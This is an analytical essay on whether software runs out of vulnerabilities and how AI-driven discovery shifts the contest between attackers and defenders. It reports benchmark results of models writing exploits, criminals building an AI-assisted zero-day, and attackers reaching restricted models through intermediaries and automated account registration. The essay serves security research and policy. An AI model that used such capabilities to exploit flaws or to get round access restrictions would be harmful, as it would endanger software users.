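Discoveries fall from 110 a year to about 15 over three years. Fitting an exponential decline to those two figures gives an estimate of about 22 remaining flaws, but the true number is 975. Discoveries have slowed because searchers have found the easy flaws and hardly any of the rest.

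The new tool then finds flaws at a rate of 485 a year, more than four times the rate at which people found them when the program was new. From then on, the hard flaws do run out, with the number remaining halving about every 1.4 years.

Brady and colleagues anticipated something like the effect of the new tool. They proved a version of Murphy's law, in which testing removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass its tests, and so leaves as many as possible for someone who uses the program differently. They add from their own experience of software development that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that another tester who takes over the "tested" program often finds important bugs quite quickly. Their mathematics assumes that the way of testing stays the same, whereas a fuzzer or a language model is like a new tester because it changes the $r_i$. A change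 in attention can have a similar effect. After Heartbleed made OpenSSL notorious, its developers fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

### The search for depletion in old software

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla used public vulnerability records to test whether programs run out of vulnerabilities. The security industry spends a great deal on finding flaws, on the theory that each one fixed leaves one fewer for attackers. Rescorla reasoned that if the theory was right, the rate of discovery in a release of a program should fall as the release ages.

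The data came from ICAT, an American government index of vulnerabilities that later became the National Vulnerability Database. Rescorla chose the programs with the most recorded flaws and dated each flaw from the release of the earliest version that ICAT listed as affected. This left 1,391 usable flaws. Rescorla looked more closely at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla then grouped the flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

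Pooling all the flaws did produce a downward curve. Much of the decline was an artefact, since a program released in 2000 could not have a five-year-old flaw by 2002, but Rescorla used the curve as the best case for depletion. The paper gives the curve's half-life as both 2.5 and 3.5 years, while the fitted numbers give about 2.8. The curve also implies that the programs had only 1,521 flaws in total, barely more than people had already found. An exponential fit gives a total that is much too low if most flaws are hard to find, as in the example above.

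Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than that there was no depletion. With only a few dozen flaws spread over several years, a moderate decline can go undetected, and Rescorla could not measure how hard people were looking. Serious flaws did not seem to be running out faster than minor ones.

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used better data on a single system, OpenBSD. They thought ICAT was unreliable on the ages of flaws, because people who report a flaw often check only recent versions. Instead, they went through OpenBSD's source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, they reasoned, less careful projects presumably would not either.

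People reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first that Ozment and Schechter studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find.

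To describe the decline, Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how software becomes more reliable. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests, and exponential models did not fit. In Musa's model the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly as $1/t$, which is the long tail that Brady and colleagues had predicted when some flaws are much harder to find than others. The model estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had already been found, which would leave about 42. That estimate is fragile, because a logarithmic curve never levels off at a final total. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code, undiscovered, for nearly the whole of the study.

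Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020. They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, of which 114 were found after the period that Ozment and Schechter covered. By that count, discoveries fell from about 20 a year to about eight, although OpenBSD's developers kept adding code. Shi and colleagues also studied 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, and found that the number of flaws per line of code fell over time in both programs. Part of this fall comes from the method, which counts only flaws found by 2020. People had had twenty years to find the flaws in releases from 1998, but only months to find those in releases from 2020. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases.

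In both OpenBSD and Firefox, the number of flaws per line of new code varied from release to release without a clear trend. So if the programs became more secure, it was because people kept repairing the old code, and the gains lasted only as long as they fixed flaws faster than new code added them.

None of these studies could measure effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied the people making the fixes. If flaws were becoming fewer and harder to fix, fixes should have become rarer. They examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat, a related server program. In Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Perhaps more flaws drew in more people, or perhaps having more people led to more fixes. Either way, a falling count alone is weak evidence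 of depletion.

### What more searching buys

Researchers can measure a fuzzer's effort exactly by counting the inputs it tries. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used this measure to ask how many more flaws a searcher finds by adding machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times, treating one machine working twice as fast as two machines. This assumes that the machines share their results instantly, so a real search would need more machines than they estimated.

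Adding machines made it much faster to find the same flaws. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in almost six hours. But finding additional flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each new flaw multiplied the number needed.

Böhme and Falk explain this with another form of the formula above. Each random input has a small chance $p_i$ of revealing flaw $i$, so the expected number of flaws found after $n$ inputs is $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^n]$. If the chances vary widely from flaw to flaw, this number grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$, as it did for Brady and colleagues.

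Once a defender has searched for flaws very thoroughly, anyone searching in the same way needs enormous computing power to find more. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, stop finding anything. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

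This is reassuring only if the attacker has no better method. Even with an unchanged fuzzer, the curve is not always smooth. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL for three months on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the fuzzer's progress into new code sped up partway through and stayed faster. They measured how much of the program the fuzzer had reached, not how many vulnerabilities it had found, but a fuzzer that reaches unexplored code will have new flaws to find there.

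### How long flaws live

Another way to look for depletion is to measure how old flaws are when people fix them. Kees Cook, a Linux kernel developer, did this on the blog codeblog (2016) for 556 kernel vulnerabilities found since 2011. They had been in the kernel for about five years on average, about the same as in a 2010 analysis. The 34 rated high averaged 6.4 years, longer than those rated medium or low. Cook commented that developers were getting better at fixing bugs but were also adding more.

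Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), with 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects. They estimated automatically when each flaw had entered the code, and checked the method against 1,171 CVEs whose origin people had already traced. The average lifetime was about four years, close to GitHub's estimate of 218 weeks. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With a four-year average, that would mean about one flaw in twelve survived for more than a decade.

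These figures depend heavily on how a study decides when a flaw was introduced. Shi and colleagues found a median lifetime of only 477 days for flaws in OpenBSD, about half of what Ozment and Schechter had found for its oldest flaws. Their main method dated each flaw to the most recent edit of the lines that its fix changed, but a programmer may have made that edit long after the flaw was introduced. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, reports that half of the flaws it examined stayed unfixed for more than a year.

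The trends over time give mixed evidence of depletion. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flaws people fixed were getting older from year to year. That would happen if searchers were working through an old stock of flaws that wasn't being replenished, but it would also happen if the projects' code was just ageing. A better sign of depletion is that vulnerable code was younger than code in general, which means that old code had fewer known flaws for its share of the program. In some projects, this age gap was growing. However, the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lives of memory flaws, the kind that fuzzers are best at finding.

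These studies measure the lifetimes only of flaws that people found with the tools of the day, so an exponential distribution of lifetimes does not contradict the long tail. In the worked example, the flaws that people found in the first three years had lived for about one year on average. Most of the program's flaws were hard ones, each of which would have taken a century to find at the same pace.

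### Adding fewer flaws

If old code slowly loses its flaws, most of the benefit of better programming should come from new code. If the four-year average and the exponential distribution hold, then after five years people will have removed about 71% of the flaws they will ever find with their present tools. New code should therefore have about three and a half times as many of these flaws as five-year-old code. Rewriting old code would be expensive and might well introduce new mistakes.

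Google's Android team built a strategy on this reasoning. It left most of its old code in C and C++, languages in which a programming mistake can let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. For new code it increasingly used memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could make such errors. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

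Vander Stoep, who works on Android security, also reports that Rust code has about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code. People have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer, but that could hardly explain a factor of a thousand. Using Rust did not slow programmers down, either. Reviewers spent 25% less time on changes in Rust, and the team had to undo them a quarter as often.

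This is the strongest pre-AI evidence that a stock of flaws can shrink substantially. In the first section's model, Rust contributes by lowering $\eta$, the rate at which programmers introduce flaws, while ordinary fixing keeps reducing the existing stock. However, the counts include only discovered flaws. Rust also does not prevent logic errors, and more than four-fifths of the vulnerabilities people now find in Android are not memory errors.

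### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery, the independent discovery of one vulnerability by two or more parties, gives another clue to how many vulnerabilities a program contains. Two people searching a program with six flaws will soon find the same one, but they may never do so if it has six thousand.

Rescorla's argument against publishing vulnerabilities turned on this. Disclosure leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those public attacks $C_{pub}$. If the finder keeps quiet, a criminal may find the same flaw, with probability $p$, and use it in secret at a cost $C_{priv}$ before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure then reduces the expected harm only if

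$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

With many flaws and little depletion, $p$ is tiny and the condition fails. When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in practice different people find the same bugs all the time. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. A year later Ozment collected some of the first data on rediscovery and used them to argue against Rescorla's position. Ozment's paper also estimated how fast OpenBSD's old flaws were running out. Ozment and Schechter revised that estimate the next year, when a larger data set showed that the depletion started later and went more slowly.

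Two larger estimates appeared in 2017. The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. It checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of them in a year. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before somebody disclosed it. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other open-source software. It counted the flaws that more than one party had reported, and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year.

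The two teams looked at different flaws. People who stockpile exploits want flaws that will last, so they have reason to prefer obscure ones. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any that other finders kept secret. The public records come from many researchers who examine the same popular programs with similar tools, often for the same rewards. Duplicate reports should come quickly for easy flaws and rarely for hard ones, so the two estimates could easily differ by a factor of three even if both teams did sound work.

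The chance of rediscovery has a large effect on Rescorla's inequality. If it is 5.7%, disclosure reduces harm only when secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones. If it is 20%, the threshold falls to four times. But over a decade, 5.7% a year adds up to a 44% chance that somebody else will find the flaw.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how quickly the stock of flaws shrinks. If others have a 5.7% chance of finding any particular flaw within a year, and all flaws are equally easy to find, then people find 5.7% of the stock each year and would take about 12 years to halve it. At rates of 15% to 20%, halving it would take three or four years. Both estimates are probably too optimistic. Flaws that somebody has already found are more likely than average to be easy to find, so undiscovered flaws should disappear more slowly.

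### Sparse or dense

The best-known form of this question comes from a 2014 speech by Dan Geer, a security analyst who then worked for the American intelligence agencies' investment fund. He asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. Geer suggested that the American government could buy vulnerabilities at far above the market price and publish them all. The plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse, because otherwise sellers would never run out of them.

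If vulnerabilities are dense, money does more good when spent on other defences than on finding more of them. Organisations can install fixes faster, divide their systems so that one break-in does not expose everything, and use languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) makes a theoretical case for density. It draws on the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve because none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and concludes that the supply is unlimited for practical purposes. The argument is less decisive than it sounds, because the halting problem only rules out a method that works for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is free of certain errors. Any fixed program also has a finite amount of code, however many flaws programmers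 could write in future.

Evidence from real programs suggests that both answers can be right at once. People searching OpenBSD in 2005 were finding its old flaws less often, yet in 2026 a language model found one they had missed. In the worked example, easy flaws are sparse by the third year, while hard ones stay dense until a better tool makes them easy enough to find and exhaust. Fixing the 970 hard flaws one at a time is a poor use of effort while searchers find ten a year, but it becomes worthwhile when they find hundreds.

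How far this goes depends on new code, which the example left out. Suppose programmers add 100 hard flaws a year. With the old tools, the stock would keep growing towards 10,000, the level at which discoveries match additions. With the new tool, it would settle at about 200.

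## How does cheap AI discovery change the contest over unknown vulnerabilities?

In the worked examples so far, one group searched a program and fixed the flaws it found. Attackers search the same programs but keep the flaws they find secret. A zero-day stops being useful to them once defenders find and fix it, so the danger depends on how many flaws only attackers know about. AI makes searching cheaper for both sides, and it is not obvious which side gains more.

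### What the models can do

The clearest improvement is in writing exploits. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, came out that month and was modestly better than Mythos Preview.

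Older benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, so university researchers built harder ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two of them. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. Each model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and an automatic checker records which of 16 abilities its exploit achieves, the highest being to run any code the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached that highest level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did so twice with proprietary software to guide it. For one vulnerability, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

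The other benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15, with two hours for each flaw and some of the usual defences switched off. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on somewhat more than a quarter of those.

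Anthropic also tested its models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Here the models had to find each flaw as well as exploit it. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose exploitation became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts per contract, and its simulated attacks stole $35 million.

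Exploits for flaws that already have a fix are cheap. Anthropic studied these exploits in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos Preview built exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft vulnerabilities, the first in 31 minutes, and an exploit cost less than $2,000. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws.

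It is harder to tell how much better the models have become at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs across 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, whose partners use Mythos Preview to secure their software, so much of the rise could come from more searching. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

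The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were far less dramatic. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but both results suggest that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws if people had used them as widely. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is more that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This advantage still matters, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from having to check.

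Discovery kept growing after Epoch AI's review. The Linux kernel's developers had been fixing about 500 CVEs per release for several years, and TechSpot (2026) reports that the number later rose to nearly 2,000. The developers' liberal policy on CVEs cannot alone explain the rise, since it already applied when the count was about 500. TechSpot also reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects.

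### From sparse to dense search

Timothée Chauvin argues that the search for vulnerabilities used to be sparse because labour was scarce. Attackers and defenders each examined a small part of an enormous body of code, so they seldom found the same flaw. This favoured attackers, because defenders rarely removed the flaws that attackers held. Fuzzing did not change this much, since somebody had to set it up for each program and many important programs got little of it. Defenders can apply a language model far more broadly and with less preparation. If they eventually find almost everything, the search becomes dense and attackers hold almost no flaws that defenders haven't also found.

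Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, had already put this reasoning into a formula. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, programmers add no more, and the two sides search independently. If attackers find a share $a$ of the flaws and defenders find and fix a share $d$, then the expected number of zero-days that attackers hold is

$$N\,a\,(1-d)$$

The table works this out for 1,000 flaws when both sides have the same coverage, meaning that they find the same share.

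| Share that each side finds | Attackers find | Defenders also find and fix | Attackers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 25% | 250 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 562.5 | 187.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |

As discovery tools improve, attackers first gain and then lose. Their stock of vulnerabilities peaks at more than five times its original size, when each side finds half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the defender's position to building a wall along a border. Attackers go through any gap, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first.

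The formula gives the number of flaws, but attackers need working exploits, and better exploit writing makes the dense end of the table more dangerous than the sparse end. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 1.7% of the flaws and Mythos Preview 17.5%. If those rates applied here, 47.5 zero-days would give attackers about one working exploit with the older model and about eight with the newer one. At the midpoint, the newer model would give them 44. Real rates will differ because the benchmark has a time limit and weakened defences, but the effects of better discovery and better exploit writing multiply. Chauvin therefore expects AI exploit writing to favour attackers as long as they have good flaws to work with, except when it is used to check reports.

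An attacker may also need only one way in. If a small program has 10 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 95% of them, attackers have less than half a zero-day on average. They still have a 39% chance of having at least one, compared with 94% when each side finds half the flaws. The security company Irregular makes the related point in *Offense at Scale* that attackers can concentrate on the weakest spot, while defenders must protect everything. Defenders therefore have to find nearly all of a program's flaws before its users are safe from this kind of attack.

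Programs will not all pass the midpoint at the same time. Chauvin thinks those that Mythos Preview has reviewed are well past it, while many others have not been searched properly. The number of zero-days attackers hold therefore depends heavily on whether both sides search the same programs. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws are in programs where both sides find 95% and half are in programs where both find 5%. Average coverage is 50%, but attackers hold only 47.5 zero-days, compared with 250 if both sides found 50% in every program. If attackers instead find 95% of the flaws in the programs defenders neglect and 5% in the others, they hold about 450.

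### When both sides find the same flaws

So far the formula has assumed that one side's discoveries say nothing about the other's. If both sides ask similar models to examine the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. They would overlap somewhat even with different tools, since everybody tends to find the easy flaws. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two sides' discoveries, with 0 for independent searches and 1 for identical ones. With equal coverage $p$, attackers then keep

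$$N\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves every figure in the last column of the table, so the peak falls from 250 to 125. The peak still occurs at 50% coverage, and the transition is still the worst period unless the overlap is complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe foresaw that automated tools might help defenders by increasing overlap, and for that reason they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

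Maintainers have since seen considerable overlap in the bugs people report. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, about being tempted to assume that others could easily find whatever a language model had found. The discussion that followed, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, contains some of the first evidence on rediscovery with AI. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that different groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things" (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*).

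ROI AI (2026), a company that uses AI to find bugs, disagreed. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of such reports were duplicates, the chance of finding none among twelve would be under 1%. That project may attract fewer searchers than Samba, or its maintainers may not have checked the reports yet.

These duplicates are an imperfect measure of the overlap between the bugs attackers find and the bugs defenders find. Some reporters had searched old versions of the kernel and found bugs that its developers had already fixed, which inflates the apparent rate of rediscovery. The reporters are also mostly defenders. Attackers can use the same models differently or deliberately search neglected code, and Chauvin says they already target code that defenders don't fuzz. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat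 Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with an add-on that gives a model more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases to help it find logic flaws it might otherwise miss.

Even an accurate duplication rate would not show how many flaws attackers have. Suppose defenders also find a third of whatever attackers find. If each side independently finds a third of all flaws, attackers keep 222 of the 1,000 as zero-days. If each side finds only 5% of the flaws, but they tend to find the same ones, attackers keep 33.

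### Copy Fail and the value of secrecy

The best-documented case of rapid rediscovery followed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that became public at the end of April 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and reported a related flaw in the kernel's code for encrypted network traffic. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw, according to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026).

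The two discoveries may not have been independent. A timeline by the security company Reconix shows that Kim's first attempt at a fix was already on a public mailing list when Chen's report arrived, so Chen could have seen it. Copy Fail had also drawn attention to this part of the kernel, and jefftk does not say whether Kim or Chen used AI. Still, the case shows how quickly two people can find the same flaw once many are searching the same code.

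Kim was following the usual procedure for Linux networking, which is to fix a flaw quickly in public while telling only a closed group why the fix matters. Kim had planned to end this period of secrecy, called an embargo, by disclosing the details on 12 May. It ended on 7 May instead, when an outsider published an exploit on the same day that developers merged the final fix. SiCk (2026) says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that one of the exploits then in circulation came from reading the public fix, not from a leak.

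AI threatens this quiet approach because a model can check every public change for signs of a security fix. Jefftk gave the kernel fix to three models, and all of them recognised it as one. When jefftk removed the accompanying description, one was sure, one thought it probable and one thought it unlikely. (This was one attempt per model, with no ordinary changes for comparison.)

Rediscovery weakens the more usual practice of private reporting with a long deadline, often 90 days. At the rates that RAND and Herr's team estimated in 2017, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw within 90 days was only 1% to 5%. If someone else found a third of flaws within a month, the chance would be about 70% over 90 days but 9% over one week. This rate is only an illustration, because Bagnall gives no period for the Samba estimate. A short embargo could therefore still protect users when a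 long one would not.

Bachmeyer (2026) would refuse embargoes for any flaw found with AI, because nobody knows who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Coopersmith (2026) reports that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seem to take a similar view. The Linux kernel's developers have a rule, set out in their documentation's *Security bugs*, that people should treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters should publish the fix but send the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately. The kernel's longest embargo for flaws reported in secret is seven days.

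Language models make it easier to build an exploit from a fix, which Bagnall sees as a reason to keep coordinating releases so that everyone who distributes the software publishes the fix at the same time. Publishing a flaw immediately protects users from anyone who has already found it, but also reveals it to everyone else. Jefftk favours very short embargoes, which AI may make practical by helping defenders write fixes faster.

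### A criminal zero-day

On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let someone who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Google told the tool's developers, who released a fix. It thinks that discovering the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

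Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script had long, textbook-style explanatory comments and an invented severity score, which are typical of a language model. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw depends more on the type of flaw. The tool's developers had added an exception that contradicted their own security check, which is the kind of logic error that fuzzers miss. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions, but human reviewers find them too.

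One exploit cannot show how common the practice is. Google caught a case in which the criminals had left obvious traces, including comments that others could easily remove. The same report describes APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploits for them. Attackers were already using AI at scale about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

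### How much a head start helps

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could search with it first. The formula strongly supports this policy. The table below shows how many zero-days attackers hold as each side's coverage of the 1,000 flaws grows from 5% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, including cases where one side is ahead.

| Attackers' coverage | No head start | Defenders one step ahead | Defenders two steps ahead | Attackers one step ahead |
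|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 25% | 187.5 | 125 | 62.5 | 237.5 |
| 50% | 250 | 125 | 25 | 375 |
| 75% | 187.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 375 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 237.5 |

A one-step lead for defenders halves the peak, and a two-step lead almost removes it. A one-step lead for attackers raises it by half. The predicted danger in the middle of the transition may therefore not appear if defenders have a head start.

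The length of the head start is less certain. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months, or about seven to thirteen months after its announcement. But that estimate is mostly about writing exploits. If older or smaller models could already find many of the same flaws, attackers could have begun searching without waiting for Mythos Preview. In that case, Project Glasswing may have helped discovery mainly by paying for a very large search by defenders.

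Attackers also get around restrictions on access. Google found some using intermediaries and automated account registration to get anonymous access to the best commercial models. Anthropic has responded with a programme that verifies legitimate security workers, so that it can block suspicious requests from everyone else more aggressively. That could preserve some advantage for defenders after a model's general release, but it doesn't stop attackers from using capable models from other companies.

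### Closed-source software

Companies such as Microsoft keep the source code of most of their products private. Their own staff can give that code to a model, while attackers usually have only the compiled program, which is much harder to read. In the example, if attackers find half as large a share of the flaws as the company does, they never hold more than 125 zero-days. So keeping source code private helps a company that searches it thoroughly.

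Keeping the source closed can also do harm, because outside researchers cannot read it either. Suppose a company finds only 5% of its product's flaws and attackers find 25% by studying the compiled program. Attackers then hold 237.5 zero-days, and the company has no volunteers to help it catch up. An open-source project with equally careless maintainers might at least benefit from the many outside reports.

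AI may also make private source code a weaker barrier to attackers. Google saw one group use Gemini to research vulnerabilities in the firmware of TP-Link network devices. Anthropic's results on Microsoft vulnerabilities suggest that an attacker with a good model can often manage without the source code once a fix shows where to look. Keeping source code private can therefore favor either attackers or defenders, depending mainly on how hard the company searches for vulnerabilities.

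### Flaws that defenders find but don't fix

All these calculations assume that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. If they instead fix only a share $f$ of their discoveries before attackers can use them, attackers can use $N\,a\,(1-fd)$ of the flaws they have found. In the table, both sides again find the same share of 1,000 flaws.

| Share that each side finds | All fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | Half fixed in time |
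|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 48 | 49 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 228 | 499 |

If defenders fix 80% in time, the attackers' stock still falls towards the end, but it remains several times larger than at the start. If they fix half or less in time, it never falls, because each increase in coverage gives attackers more flaws than it takes away. This is the only one of the four changes that can remove the eventual benefit to defenders entirely. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the same problem in terms of money, since the later gains for defenders depend on organisations investing in defence.

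Publishing a fix can reveal flaws that attackers would never have found themselves. Before the search, when defenders and attackers had each found 5% of the flaws, a user who installed half of the fixes faced an average of 47.5 zero-days and 25 N-days. If defenders get a large head start and find 95% of the flaws while attackers find only 5%, the same user faces an average of 2.5 zero-days but 475 N-days. If attackers could build exploits for 18 out of every 21 N-days, as Mythos Preview did with the Microsoft flaws, they could exploit about 407 of them.

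In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier argues that whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage depends on the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. Large organisations test updates before installing them because a faulty update can stop their systems from working. If AI can write reliable fixes and speed up the testing, Schneier expects defenders to gain the advantage. Otherwise, attackers will still have time to exploit each flaw after its fix is released.

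## Are the programs most searched by AI running out of vulnerabilities?

In the calculations above, defenders pull clearly ahead only after they have found well over half of a program's flaws. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods (older models and fuzzers) together found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code that Mythos Preview reviewed. Nobody had ever searched most of this code for vulnerabilities, so the easy ones were still there, and Chauvin argues that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right lines. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did.

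Alternatively, each better model may find many flaws that earlier models could not, as the new tool did in the example with 970 hard flaws. The two views imply different results for a second search. If a first search finds 300 severe flaws and they are 75% of the total, even a perfect second search of the same code will find only 100 more. If better models keep finding flaws that were previously out of reach, the second search could find 300 again, or more. Firefox and the Linux kernel come closest to a test, because people have searched both repeatedly with different models.

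### The spring search of Firefox

In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of Firefox flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system, which they describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). They had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on risky code in earlier years, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The new system lets a model write and run test cases, so it can drop any suspected bug that it cannot reproduce. The engineers essentially told the model that there was a bug in a particular part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. They ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and fed the results into Mozilla's normal process for removing duplicates, judging severity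 and releasing fixes.

Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and switched to an early version of Mythos Preview once it had access. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, up from 60 to 70 a month in February and March and 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

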